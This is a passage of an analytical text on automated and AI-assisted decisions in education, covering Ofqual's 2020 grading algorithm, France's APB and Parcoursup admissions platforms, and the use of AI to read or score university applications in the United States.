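If H was below 5, students received their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the model alone set the distribution of grades. Between 5 and 15, the result was a blend of the two, with a weight of (15 − H)/10 on the teachers' grades. A class of eight with 24 past pupils has an H of 12, so the teachers' grades had a weight of 30%. The class of 20 above has an H of 30, so its teacher's A* had no effect on the result.

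Ofqual knew that this would favour small classes, because it expected teachers to be generous. It could have held national results steady by marking larger classes down, but it decided that this would be unfair to the pupils in them and accepted some grade inflation instead. The effect varied widely by subject, as these figures from the technical report show.

| Subject | Schools where teachers' grades stood | Schools where the model alone applied | Rise in A and A* since 2019 (percentage points) |
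|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 69% | 3% | 16.5 |
| German | 70% | 2% | 13.3 |
| History | 11% | 56% | 1.6 |
| Maths | 9% | 71% | 0.8 |
| Psychology | 8% | 71% | 0.5 |

Independent (fee-paying) schools tend to have small classes, and sixth-form and further education colleges tend to have large ones. At independent schools the share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points, to 48.6%. At the colleges it rose by 0.3 points, to 20.8%. Many people took this as proof that the formula favoured the rich.

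The figure for state comprehensives also rose, by two points from a much lower base, which was about the same proportional increase as at independent schools. At grade C and above, comprehensives gained slightly more than independent schools. Colleges clearly did worst on every comparison. Ofqual's own analysis found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against any social group, and the rule about class size did not refer to fees. But whatever the cause, a college student had a real grievance if they lost a grade that a pupil in a class of four would have kept.

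### The results and the retreat

The boards published the grades on 13 August. The grades were generous nationally, with 27.6% at A or A*, up from 25.2% the year before, but they often looked harsh to individual pupils. Of 718,276 A-level grades, the model lowered 39.1%, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Most reductions were by one grade, but about 25,000 were by two or more. Since most pupils take three subjects, the share who had at least one grade lowered was presumably well above 39%.

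Ofqual had tested the method on 2019 data. In 51 of 55 subjects, it put more than 90% of pupils within one grade of their real result, which Ofqual considered broadly comparable to the consistency of ordinary exam marking. Exam grades can be wrong too, but an applicant whose offer depends on a particular grade could lose their place if the calculated result is one grade too low.

Schools had little chance to spot problems beforehand. Ofqual released a film and a factsheet on its approach but withheld the precise details until results day. Its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) explained that this was to stop anyone working out the grades early. Pupils could not appeal directly. Their schools could, but only on limited grounds such as wrong data, and nobody could challenge a pupil's place in the ranking.

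Scotland had already abandoned its own calculated grades on 11 August. In England, the government promised that pupils could use a mock exam result if it was better than their calculated grade. Ofqual published rules for this on 15 August and withdrew them within hours. Pupils demonstrated in London, some of them swearing at "the algorithm" outside the education ministry. On 17 August, four days after results day, Ofqual and the government backed down and decided that each pupil would receive the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated grade. *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), Ofqual's later update, confirms this rule.

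The grades were easier to correct than the university places, because universities had already spent four days turning applicants away and giving their places to others. UCAS estimated that about 15,000 applicants rejected by their first-choice university now met its offer with the corrected grades. The government lifted its temporary cap on student numbers, and later the separate cap on medicine and dentistry, but laboratory space and hospital placements were still limited, and some applicants had to wait a year.

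### Whether a computer had decided

Data protection law restricts solely automated decisions that seriously affect people. On 14 August, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, reported Ofqual's view that the model involved no automated decision-making because teachers and exam board staff took part in deciding the grades. Students who threatened to sue disagreed. Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology and law, supported one of them, Curtis Parfitt-Ford. Ofqual reversed the policy before any court could rule.

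Ofqual's argument has some merit. The model could not have produced any results without teachers' judgement. Teachers ranked every pupil, and a pupil they moved from tenth to third might gain two grades.

But supplying information is different from deciding. RisCanvi, the Catalan tool, also runs on answers that staff enter, and an online loan application runs on answers from the customer. If supplying information counted as deciding, hardly any decision would be solely automated. The better test is whether somebody with the power to change the result looked at it before it took effect. In an ordinary year, senior examiners look at pupils' scripts before they recommend grade boundaries. In 2020, as the technical report acknowledges, there was no work to look at. The teacher in the invented class ranked the girl first and believed that she deserved an A*, but nobody decided that she should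 have an A.

On that test, the answer would depend on class size. In the smallest classes, a teacher chose the grade, so no automated decision took place. In classes with an H above 15, the claimants had by far the stronger case. In the classes in between, the teacher's judgement might count for 90% or 10%, and it is hard to see where a court could have drawn the line.

### The Norwegian regulator and the International Baccalaureate

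Norway's data protection authority avoided this problem when it dealt with the International Baccalaureate (IB), a school diploma. The Swiss-based organisation behind the IB offers its curriculum in 150 countries, according to EFTA-Studies, a legal commentary site. The IB had also cancelled its exams and used what it called an awarding model. According to the University of Bergen's announcement *Spring guest lectures in data protection and GDPR*, the press reported that students had received significantly lower grades than they expected. Graduates and parents wrote to the Norwegian Ministry of Education and Research (2020), which asked the IB for an urgent explanation of how it had reached the grades.

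The IB was less open than Ofqual. Privacy International's *International Baccalaureate grade-predicting algorithm reinforces historical inequalities* reports that the IB declined to publish its model and insisted, against expert opinion, that the model was not an algorithm. The IB also pointed out that average scores were in line with earlier years. This did not address the complaint, because individual errors can cancel out in an average.

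O'Hare and Amparbeng's *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures* reports that the Norwegian regulator issued a draft decision on 8 August ordering the IB to redo the grades. The regulator objected that the IB had based them on "school context" and "historical data", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020). The IB had until 21 August to respond. By 17 August, the day England reversed its policy, the IB had adjusted its results and promised that no student would get a lower grade than before. *Ofqual and the International Baccalaureate* (2020), a post on the data protection blog Information Rights and Wrongs, suggests that the Norwegian investigation may have been one of the reasons.

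The regulator's draft order would have required the IB to rectify the grades, and rectification is the law's remedy for inaccurate personal data. On this view, a grade that reflects how other people did at the same school is false information about the student who receives it, even if a committee produced it by hand. The regulator therefore did not need to decide how large a part humans had played in the grading. The same reasoning would have applied to Ofqual's model, which relied at least as openly on a school's past results, but it would not have helped a pupil whose teacher had misjudged her.

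### What people were rejecting

The prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm" for the affair, which people often cite as the time the British public refused to let a computer decide. The pupils' slogans fit that account, but other facts do not.

Formulas had been shaping A-level grades for years. In a normal summer, exam boards use the same kind of table, linking GCSE results to A-level results, to predict how many pupils nationally should get each grade, and examiners consider that prediction when they set the grade boundaries. Few pupils knew this, and those who did were not protesting. Unlike in 2020, the statistics in a normal year affect only the boundaries, and a pupil's own answers determine which side of a boundary she falls on.

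The final settlement also kept the algorithm's grades where they were higher than the teachers' grades, which was true of about 2% of grades. If people had objected to an algorithm deciding at all, some of them should have complained about these grades too.

The explanation that pupils objected to being graded on their school's past results fits better. It accounts for the Norwegian draft order and the anger of able pupils at schools with poor results, and it matches the complaints that Binns and colleagues heard about judging one person by others. The calculation for the class of 20 is simple enough to do by hand. If a panel of experienced examiners had done it that way and signed the result, the girl at the top would have had the same complaint.

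A third possibility is that people mostly rejected bad news. Ofqual had publicised its approach before results day, but the large protests began only when pupils saw their grades. The replacement raised hundreds of thousands of grades and lowered none, so we cannot tell from its popularity which method people thought fairer. A-level pupils may well have judged the process by their own results, as students tended to do in the experiment by Esch and colleagues. Nobody has seen how the public would react to a formula that graded pupils on their school's past results and raised most of their grades.

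Still, thousands of pupils miss their offers in exams every summer, and this does not usually force officials to abandon the system. Disappointment seems to become a public grievance when people can point to something illegitimate in its cause. In 2020 they could point to pupils who had lost grades without having had the chance to earn them. Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, told MPs that September that the mistake had been to believe the public would ever accept grades awarded this way.

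The grades that replaced the model's were also flawed. Teachers would have given an A* to 13.9% of entries, compared with 7.7% in 2019, and because pupils received the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's, the final share could not be lower than 13.9%. Ofqual interviewed teachers and found that almost all had generally predicted how a pupil would do on a good day. Each prediction may be reasonable, but in any year some pupils have a bad day, so the grades are too high overall. Schools had also taken different approaches, so pupils whose teachers had graded strictly competed for university places with pupils whose teachers had been more lenient.

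Teachers can also misjudge particular kinds of pupil. The economist Gill Wyness found in 2016 that able university applicants from poorer homes were more likely than equally able applicants from richer ones to have their grades predicted too low. Her work concerned the ordinary predictions on application forms, so it does not prove that the same happened in 2020, but teachers made both sets of judgements. A bright pupil at a struggling school could lose out under either method, though under the teachers' grades somebody who had read her essays had to decide her grade.

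### What AI may do in marking now

Ofqual's present rules on AI would not have stopped the 2020 model. Ofqual (2024) follows a government definition of AI as adaptive and autonomous, and warns against confusing AI with the statistical modelling that exam boards use to support human decisions. The 2020 formula followed fixed steps and did not adapt. The rules' main prohibition also concerns the marking of pupils' work, and in 2020 the boards had no work to mark.

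That prohibition dates from September 2023, when Ofqual told exam boards and other awarding organisations that they may not use AI as the sole marker. It rests partly on Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", which the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications quotes in its notice *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*. The other grounds are the risk of bias, inaccuracy and marks that nobody can explain. Better software might reduce those risks, but it still would not be a person, so Ofqual would also have to change its rules to allow AI as the sole marker.

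AI may help people mark exams. Ofqual (2026), published in January, calls it promising for checking quality and training markers but "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking. That month the regulator's head, Ian Bauckham, told MPs that AI could detect unexpected patterns in an examiner's marking. Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework* reports that he said it should not mark alone because it still makes mistakes and its marks are hard to challenge. By July, according to FE Week's *More scrutiny of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*, he acknowledged that AI already cuts costs and increases accuracy in parts of the system, but maintained that it was worse at marking than enthusiasts believed. Ofqual updated its policy paper that month, but BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*,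 which passes on the regulator's announcement, reports that the approach has not changed.

According to an article in Tes, an education magazine, Ofqual's broader reason is that pupils take standardised tests on the promise that the results will be worth something, which holds only while the public trusts the marking. That concern is understandable after 2020. But people can also trust human marking because they don't know how it is done. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, from the e-Assessment Association, whose members include technology providers with an interest in the matter, points out that human markers get tired and drift from the standard. It cites a project in which AI agreed with carefully checked marks more than 91% of the time and passed doubtful answers to a person. The association does not say how often a single human marker agrees with the same checked marks, which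 one would need to know to judge that figure.

People already disagree about where AI stops helping and starts deciding in coursework, which teachers mark themselves. In November 2026 a dispute broke out over guidance from the Joint Council for Qualifications, the exam boards' joint body. According to Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots*, a summary of press reports, teachers may use tools such as ChatGPT to help with marking, provided that AI is never the sole or primary means. Will Van Reyk, who is in charge of innovation at a London school, objected that teachers had received no training for this, that they could use any chatbot they liked, and that nobody had shown that such tools mark accurately. The council and Ofqual replied that expert human oversight must remain.

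Whether it does will depend on how teachers work. A teacher who marks thirty essays and then asks a chatbot to look for inconsistencies uses it as a check. A teacher who first asks it for thirty marks and then skims the essays may change very few of the marks, as the staff in Catalonia do. The mark sheet would not show which method the teacher had used.

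## France's national platform for university places

Most people who want to start a degree in France apply through a national website. Until 2017 this was Admission Post-Bac (APB), which allocated places on the most popular university degrees by computer, drawing lots as a last resort. Under its successor, Parcoursup, a committee for each course ranks the applicants. France made this change partly because its data protection regulator had objected that no human took part in the decision.

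### How Admission Post-Bac filled a course

APB grew out of an admissions system for selective courses, such as the preparatory classes that lead to the elite colleges. The Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, describes the matching in *Admission post-bac et accès à l'enseignement supérieur* (2017). Applicants listed their choices in order of preference, without knowing which courses would accept them, and the selective courses ranked the applicants. Software compared the lists and offered each applicant the best available match. The applicant could accept the offer, refuse it, or wait for a course higher on their list in one of two further rounds.

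When the platform went national in 2009, it also had to handle ordinary university degrees. Most of these are open to anyone who has passed the baccalauréat, the school-leaving exam, so the universities did not rank applicants. If a degree had too few places, a second program sorted applicants by education district, then by where they had put the degree on their list, then by family situation, and used random numbers to break any remaining ties.

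Suppose a psychology degree has 300 places, and 420 local applicants with the same family situation list it first. The software puts the 420 in random order and admits the first 300, so each has a 71% chance, whatever their marks. A local applicant who listed the degree second can get in during that round only if somebody drops out. The draw therefore gave equal chances only to applicants who tied on the other criteria, and an applicant who listed a more popular degree first could lose priority for their next choice.

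A member of parliament later told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, that nearly 170 courses had used the draw. When the main procedure ended in mid-July 2017, more than 86,000 applicants of all kinds still had no offer.

### The regulator's notice

The regulator, the CNIL, received a complaint about APB in November 2016 and inspected it the following March. The CNIL's *Décision n° MED-2017-053 du 30 août 2017* (2017) found that the allocation of places on non-selective degrees was entirely automated. Universities had no control over the result. When an applicant challenged a refusal, the ministry replied that the course was full and cited the legal criteria, but nobody re-examined the case. The replies did not mention that an algorithm had ranked the applicants.

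French law at the time prohibited decisions with legal effects that were based solely on automated processing meant to profile a person. The CNIL considered sorting people by district, preference and family situation to be profiling of this kind. It gave the ministry three months to stop and told it to provide for human intervention that could consider what applicants had to say.

The ministry might have complied without having someone read every file, by appointing officials to reconsider disputed cases, and it could perhaps have kept the draw. But according to AFP's *Etudes supérieures* (2017), APB had been criticised all summer. When the notice became public on 28 September, the government confirmed that it would replace the platform.

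### Committees, spreadsheets and the order of offers

A law of 8 March 2018 created Parcoursup and set up committees to examine applications to each course. In a later amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, the government said it had designed the law to require human intervention, following the CNIL's decision. The software changed less. The ministry told the Cour des comptes, for its 2020 report on the reform, that it had rewritten nearly 30% of the old platform's code.

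Selective courses can still refuse applicants. Ordinary degree courses cannot, but they can require remedial classes or put applicants on a waiting list, which amounts to a refusal if the places run out. Applicants no longer rank their choices in advance, and each committee sees only the application to its own course.

To help with the ranking, the ministry supplies a spreadsheet in which a committee gives each mark a weight. The table shows five invented applicants for two places on a law degree. Marks are out of 20, and the teachers' assessment counts for 20% of each total.

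| Applicant | French | History | Teachers' assessment | Total with French 50%, history 30% | Total with French 30%, history 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 16 | 14 | 15 | 15.2 | 14.8 |
| Bilal | 14 | 16 | 14 | 14.6 | 15.0 |
| Clara | 15 | 12 | 14 | 13.9 | 13.3 |
| David | 13 | 15 | 13 | 13.6 | 14.0 |
| Emma | 12 | 13 | 15 | 12.9 | 13.1 |

The committee chooses the first set of weights, which ranks the applicants in the order shown in the table. It then reads the files, learns that David was ill for a term, and moves him above Clara. The head of the university approves the list and sends it to Parcoursup.

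The national software may then change the order to meet a minimum share of scholarship holders and, for ordinary degrees, a limit on applicants from other districts. Suppose the first two names must include a scholarship holder, and Emma is the only one. She moves up to second, and the order becomes Anna, Emma, Bilal, David, Clara. Anna and Emma receive offers. Anna prefers another course that has also accepted her, so her place goes to Bilal. David is next if somebody else withdraws.

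The committee moved David ahead of Clara on reading his file, but the second set of weights would have done the same without anyone opening a file. The Cour des comptes found such a difference in weights between two Paris law degrees, one of which favoured the French exam mark and the other history and geography.

### The fight over the local formulas

The ministry publishes the code of the national matching algorithm, but the law protected the committees' formulas as part of their confidential deliberations. Only a refused applicant could ask for the criteria and the reasons for the decision, and only after it was made.

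The student union UNEF asked universities for the formulas and went to court when they refused. A court in Guadeloupe ruled in its favour in February 2019, but in June the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, overturned that decision. UNEF then challenged the law itself. Its lawyer, Paul Mathonnet, argued in AEF info's *QPC Parcoursup* (2020) that a committee is not deliberating about anyone when it sets up a formula, so publishing it would reveal no deliberations.

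The Constitutional Council had already considered administrative algorithms in its *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), on a new data protection law. It accepted that an algorithm may be the sole basis of some administrative decisions, provided that the authority can explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm worked in their case. This rules out algorithms that revise their own rules without the authority's control. The duty to explain came from *Amendement n° CL237* (2018), by the member of parliament Paula Forteza. APB's sorting rules would have been easy to explain, although the ministry had made little effort to do so.

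A different rule for university places kept the admissions committees' work confidential. *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020* (Conseil constitutionnel, 2020) upheld that confidentiality, partly because the procedure was not fully automated. An algorithm could not be the only basis for a decision, since the committee and then the head of the institution had to assess the applicant's merits. As a condition, the decision required every institution to publish, after each year's admissions, the criteria it used and the extent to which it relied on algorithms.

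Both the students' union UNEF and the ministry treated the ruling as a victory. UNEF's *Parcoursup* (2020) said that opacity was over, while the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur's *Parcoursup* (2020) welcomed a ruling that validated the way committees examined files. The ministry was more accurate, because a report on the criteria need not include the formula. A student who knows that marks count for 60% also needs the weight of each subject to work out a score.

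The ruling's weak point is that the Council relied on what the law required of committees and did not investigate what they actually did. The case for keeping a committee's discussions private is reasonable if it really discusses each applicant, but Mathonnet's argument is much stronger if the committee mostly agrees on weights and then uses a spreadsheet to rank applicants.

### How much the committees read

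The 2020 audit by the Cour des comptes suggests that many committees worked in the second way. In 2019, 33% of courses used the ministry's spreadsheet, but these courses received applications from 66% of candidates. Some other courses used their own software, and some with few applicants ranked them by hand. The auditors found that human intervention was marginal on courses with thousands of applications and a few weeks or even days to rank them. Committee members deliberated when they chose the weights, and afterwards might discuss only a few unusual cases, such as files with missing marks.

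The auditors also trained a statistical model on the applicant rankings from four very popular courses, using 56 facts about the applicants, to estimate which facts had affected the rankings.

| Course, 2019 | Marks and school's assessment | Statement of motivation | All criteria that are easy to automate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, first university | 90% | 0% | 97% |
| Law, second university | 80% | 0% | 88% |
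| Science preparatory class, first school | 76% | 1% | 81% |
| Science preparatory class, second school | 60% | 30% | 60% |

The last column doesn't measure automation directly, because a criterion that is easy to automate may still have been applied by hand. The estimates for the preparatory classes are also much less precise, possibly because their committees made more individual judgements, which are hard to reproduce with a model. The zeros for the law degrees are still informative; applicants had to write a statement for each choice, and the auditors concluded that hardly any committee took it into account.

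Human control over the criteria did not guarantee fairness either. The auditors said that up to 20% of committees for the most oversubscribed ordinary degrees took account of the applicant's school, though the ministry disputed this. One university president said he had done so to protect pupils whose schools marked strictly. His motive was decent, but a school's reputation is a poor guide to its marking. Of two Paris schools with excellent exam results, one had marked its pupils 1.2 points too low and the other slightly too high. Pupils could gain or lose because of where they had studied, as with the English grades of 2020, although here a committee had chosen the rule.

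The CNIL considered Parcoursup lawful on the assumption that committees never fully automated their work. One of its officials admitted to senators in 2019 that the CNIL could not be certain of this and lacked the means to check every institution. In a report on public algorithms in general, the national ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits (2025), still questioned how substantial human involvement was in "partially automated" decisions.

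Having people read every application would take a lot of time. Courbon and Gumbs (2026), in *Mission flash sur Parcoursup*, a parliamentary inquiry, give the example of a school in Bordeaux that received 2,935 applications for 96 preparatory places in 2018. At ten minutes each, reading them would take one person 489 hours, or more than three months. The workload has grown since. In 2026, 1,046,000 people applied and made 14 million choices between them (Parcoursup, 2026). At ten minutes per choice, reading would take about 2.3 million hours, although some choices share a single file.

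Courses now display their criteria with percentages, but the members of parliament Courbon and Gumbs fear that the first sort often uses only numbers. They describe a pupil rejected by a selective course at the first stage. The course had advertised motivation as "essential" and worth 15%, yet the explanation the pupil obtained mentioned only marks and their weights. This is one case, and an incomplete explanation doesn't prove that nobody read the pupil's motivation statement, but the pupil had no way to find out. Courbon and Gumbs want courses to publish their sorting algorithms, reveal any automatic cut-off and, with some exceptions, stop asking for the statement.

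Dropping the statement would make the procedure more honest but remove one of the few places where applicants can say something about themselves. The inquiry also suggested a better formula. Sciences Po Bordeaux, a selective institute, compares each pupil's marks with the class average, which helps pupils whose teachers mark strictly. Scholarship holders rose from 6.5% of its intake in 2017 to between 10% and 11.5% since 2019. The institute also began attracting many more applicants through Parcoursup and expanded its work with disadvantaged schools, so the formula alone doesn't explain the rise.

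The reform let universities decide what counts and correct a score when a file contains something unusual. But many applicants to popular courses probably still had no person weigh their case. A committee that sets weights in advance is making a general rule, much as the ministry did for APB, even if the committee knows the subject better.

### Why a lottery seemed worse

APB's random draw avoided several complaints that people make about risk scores. It made no prediction, judged nobody by the record of similar people and could not favour pupils from more prestigious schools. It seems the fairest way to choose among people with an equal claim. Yet even the university presidents' association, whose members had to do the extra work of ranking, said it did not regret the end of the draw, according to *Parcoursup* (Chouiter, 2020).

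The simplest explanation is that applicants did not think their claims were equal. The draw gave no weight to the excellent marks some pupils had worked for. Pupils could improve their odds only by living in the right district and listing the degree first. As with the English grades, conducting the draw by hand would not have resolved the complaint.

The draw also broke what many saw as a promise. The baccalauréat was supposed to give access to university, but some people who passed it lost the draw for the degree they wanted. They might have objected to any way of rationing places. Parcoursup, the new platform, no longer draws lots, yet one opponent still called it a "digital lottery" in a question to the Assemblée nationale.

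In a 2025 survey cited by Courbon and Gumbs, 34% of final-year pupils thought Parcoursup was fair and 53% found it transparent. Without the same survey for APB, we can't say whether fairness ratings rose, but ending the lottery clearly did not satisfy most pupils. On 17 February 2026, the day the inquiry reported, Ciotti, Allegret-Pilot and colleagues introduced a bill to abolish the platform (*Proposition de loi relative à la suppression de Parcoursup*, 2026).

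The best argument against the draw is that it ignored marks, which presumably help predict who will cope with a law degree. A student who fails has used a place that somebody else wanted. But Courbon and Gumbs report that failure rates on ordinary degrees have hardly fallen since 2018, and that students change course about as often as before. This is weak evidence against ranking, since many degrees have room for everyone who applies, but it does suggest that the gain from selecting students by their files is modest.

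A draw could also be limited to applicants with almost the same overall mark. Clara and David are 0.3 points apart under one set of weights and 0.7 points apart, in the opposite order, under the other. A committee with time to read both files might find a good reason to prefer one of them. If it has no time, its choice depends on the weights it picked, and Clara may conclude she was the weaker applicant when she was only unlucky.

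## AI that reads or assesses applications in the United States and Australia

In France, each committee chooses the weights in its own formula, whereas the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin had a program work out the weights from the department's past decisions. From 2013 until 2020, the department used this program, GRADE (Graduate Admissions Evaluator), on doctoral applications. Other American universities now use AI to score essays or summarise school records, but they stress that it does not admit or refuse anybody. An Australian university wants AI to make some offers without anyone checking them.

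### GRADE and the copying of past decisions

In *GRADE*, Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) report training the program on 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012, each labelled with the committee's decision. They used logistic regression to identify what predicted admission. Good undergraduate marks and a high score in the mathematical part of the GRE, a standard entrance test, were strong predictors. In letters of recommendation, words such as "best" and "research" predicted admission, while "good" and "class" predicted rejection. The developers left out the applicant's own statement because its wording did not improve the predictions. They also had no reliable way to include publications or awards.

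One of the heaviest weights went to the university the applicant had last attended. GRADE estimated how often the committee admitted people from there, using a formula that avoids extreme estimates when few people have applied:

estimated chance = (a + admitted) / (a + b + applicants)

Suppose a = 1 and b = 5, so that an unknown university starts at 1/6, or 17%. If 12 people have applied from a university and the committee admitted six, the estimate rises to 7/18, or 39%. If the committee rejected all 12, the estimate falls to 1/18, or 6%. GRADE used a version of this on a logarithmic scale. The next applicant from that university starts at a disadvantage because the committee rejected the 12 before her, much like the English pupils whose grades depended on earlier classes.

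In 2013 GRADE scored 588 new applicants from 0 to 5. The 148 in the middle got a full review, which took about 20 minutes. For the 27 at the top and the 413 at the bottom, a committee member only had to check the score, which took about four minutes. The reviewer saw the score with the file, along with the applicant's two strongest and two weakest points, and looked for things GRADE could not take into account, such as publications. A reviewer who disagreed with the score had to do a full review.

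A person could therefore change the result, but doing so took much longer than accepting it. The trial a year earlier had a stronger safeguard. Reviewers scored each file without seeing GRADE's output, and the committee dropped an application after one review only if the reviewer and GRADE both favoured rejection. That procedure reduced the number of reviews by 24%. The 2013 method cut full reviews per applicant by 71% compared with 2011, and the developers estimate that it cut the committee's time by 74%.

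It is hard to tell how many good applicants the quick checks missed. Some committee members ignored the instructions and wrote 150 full reviews that were not required, and Waters and Miikkulainen report that these did not affect the outcome. This is mildly reassuring, though these reviewers could also see the score. GRADE predicted 87.1% of the committee's decisions correctly, while predicting that every applicant would be rejected would have been correct 84.4% of the time. Even that small margin is hard to interpret, because a low score may have contributed to the rejection it predicted.

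Few outsiders knew about GRADE until late 2020, when its developers gave a talk to physicists at the University of Maryland. According to Inside Higher Ed, the chair of the physics department, Steve Rolston, objected that the developers had built in whatever bias their committee had in 2013. He also pointed out that such a program has no correct answer to check against. Anyone can check whether a photograph shows a dog, but a program can accurately predict a committee's decision even when that decision is wrong. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of AI and Admissions*, a blog post for the Law School Admission Council, Lowry makes the similar point that any AI trained on past admissions favours people who resemble those admitted before.

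The developers answered that GRADE was only supposed to reproduce the committee's judgement, and that it gave no weight to gender or ethnicity when they included them in the data. This suggests that neither improved the prediction once GRADE had the other information, but it doesn't rule out bias. As critics pointed out, a program can undervalue women's colleges or historically black universities without knowing anyone's sex or race. Manish Raghavan, a doctoral student who had researched bias in algorithms, was surprised that nobody seemed to have compared the scores of different groups.

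Without GRADE, the committee still has its own habits, but its members can change their minds from one year to the next. A program trained on old decisions applies the old preferences until somebody retrains it. Even retraining would only partly help, because reviewers made the newer decisions with GRADE's scores in front of them.

The department stopped using GRADE in early 2020, according to Texas Standard, but did not announce this until 1 December, while the developers were still giving their talk. In its tweet, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the department mentioned the potential to encode bias. A university spokesperson told Inside Higher Ed that the program had become too difficult to maintain.

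### Virginia Tech's second reader

Virginia Tech uses AI for a narrower task, scoring essays. According to its *FAQs* (2025), two people used to score each essay on a 12-point scale, and a third stepped in if their scores differed by more than four points. Since the 2025-26 admissions round, one person and a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have scored each essay. A second person reads it if the two scores differ by more than two points.

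The university made this change because it received so many applications. Fortune (2025) reports that 57,622 people applied for 7,000 places in one year, and that 200 readers struggled to keep up. Each applicant typically answers four short questions, according to the Bulgarian news report *AI чете есета, подпомага за подбора на студенти в САЩ* (Dnes.bg). At two minutes per answer, reading every answer once takes about 7,700 hours. This is close to the 8,000 hours the university says it saves, so the saving comes from removing one human reading of nearly every essay.

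The lower limit protects some applicants better than the old one. If the reader gives an essay 9 and the AI gives it 6, a second person now reads it, whereas the same gap between two human readers used to trigger no further reading. But the limit helps only when the scores differ. Suppose an odd but brilliant essay deserves 11. A tired reader gives it 5, and the AI, which has learned to score conventional structure higher, gives it 6, so nobody reads it again. A second human reader might have made the same mistake, but might also have given it 11, which would have triggered a third reading.

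Meredith Broussard, a New York University professor who studies the ethics of AI, argues in the Dnes.bg report that AI scoring rewards predictable writing. If she is right, the AI will tend to miss less predictable essays. Juan Espinoza, who is in charge of enrolment at Virginia Tech, defends the system as consistent. He points out in the Los Angeles Times' *AI is scoring college essays and conducting interviews* (2026) that AI, unlike people, does not get tired or have bad days. That consistency is an advantage, but it also means the AI will repeat any mistake on every similar essay.

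The FAQs do not explain whether readers see the AI's score before they give their own. If they do, a reader who is torn between 5 and 9 may choose a score close to the AI's 6, and the two scores would then not differ enough to bring in a second person. Hiding the AI's score until the reader has finished would prevent this with little extra effort.

Admissions staff then decide who gets in, and the essay is only part of what they consider. In an interview republished in COWC's *College Admissions News*, Espinoza said that the review depends mainly on an applicant's grades, the difficulty of their courses and their choice of main subject. A wrong essay score should therefore matter mostly for applicants near the borderline.

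The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill began using software in 2019 to score application essays for grammar and writing quality, according to *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025), an article in its student newspaper, The Daily Tar Heel. EdScoop's *UNC uses AI to auto-score enrollment application essays* reports that the scores ran from one to four. The university has since reversed the policy. According to CNN's *As students rely on AI in college applications, admissions offices scramble* (2026), it said applicants' widespread use of AI writing tools had made the ratings less useful. Bringing back human readers does not solve this problem, because they too can learn little about an applicant from grammar that a chatbot may have corrected.

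### Summaries at Syracuse

Syracuse University, a private university in New York State, announced in November 2026 that AI would "conduct the first review" of applicants' transcripts, the school records of their courses and marks. According to Higher Ed Dive, the AI converts the marks to a single scale, gathers information about the applicant's school and adds a short draft summary to the application. Admissions readers can also ask the AI questions about an applicant. They still review every application, and the dean of admissions, Denny Nicholson, said that "AI does not admit or deny any student".

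That may well be true, but it leaves open how much the AI influences the people who do. The admissions reader is the person who could change the result. Syracuse has announced no equivalent of Virginia Tech's two-point rule, which brings in another person when something looks wrong. The reader can presumably open the original transcript, but the summary saves time only if they don't have to read all of it.

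A reader can easily catch some errors by comparing the summary with the transcript, such as a C in chemistry that should be a B. Omissions are harder to spot. Suppose a pupil took two advanced courses because her school offered only two. A summary that reports "two advanced courses" is accurate, but makes her look less ambitious than somebody who took five out of 20. Information about the school should help, if the summary includes it. Otherwise the reader has to think to ask the AI how many advanced courses the school offers. Many people who object to risk scores complain that a formula leaves out facts that matter. At Syracuse a human can add such a fact, provided they realise it is missing.

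Converting marks to one scale also involves judgement, because an average of 92% may be harder to achieve at one school than at another. The University of Pennsylvania uses AI to help interpret transcripts and grading scales too, but calls this "administrative rather than evaluative". Its staff review the results before they affect an applicant's file. That seems better than relying on readers to notice mistakes while forming an opinion of the applicant.

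Busy readers skim, and a good summary could draw their attention to something they would otherwise have missed. Syracuse University tested its system on past applications from which it had removed personal information. To find out whether the summaries change decisions, it could give one group of readers the files alone and another group the same files with summaries. The university hopes that AI will speed up decisions and give staff more time with applicants. But its *An Update on Our Enrollment Outlook* warned in June 2026 of a missed enrolment target and a budget deficit, and a university short of money might use the time saved to employ fewer readers instead.

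The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) uses AI to collect evidence rather than summarize it. According to the Los Angeles Times, an AI voice interviews some applicants about research projects they have submitted, and lecturers and admissions officers then review the video. About 10% of recent early applicants had such an interview. Because reviewers can see and hear what the applicant said, they can allow for a badly chosen question, which they could not do with only a summary of the answers.

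### An experiment with two scores

It would be wrong to plant false scores in real applicants' files to see whether admissions officers notice, just as it would be in real prisoners' files. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test without doing this. They used two models that were about equally good but often disagreed about the same applicant, and randomly chose which model's score the officers saw.

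The experiment took place during the 2022 admissions round at an unnamed, highly selective American university. It covered 19,545 applications, of which the university accepted 5.4%. Fewer applicants were submitting standardised test scores after the pandemic, and the university wanted another signal to help its officers decide where to focus. Like GRADE, the models predicted admission from past decisions. They used school marks, courses, scores from some subject tests, essays, activities and personal characteristics, but not letters of recommendation or scores from the SAT and ACT, the main general entrance tests. One model was trained on a single year's applications and the other on two years'. Their AUCs for 2022's early applicants were 0.81 and 0.82.

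Each model sorted the applicants into ten equal bands, with band 10 for those most likely to get in. The officers saw one band next to each application and did not know which model it came from. No band led to automatic admission or refusal. Officers could use the bands to read promising applications earlier, or to pick out applications that might otherwise get little attention.

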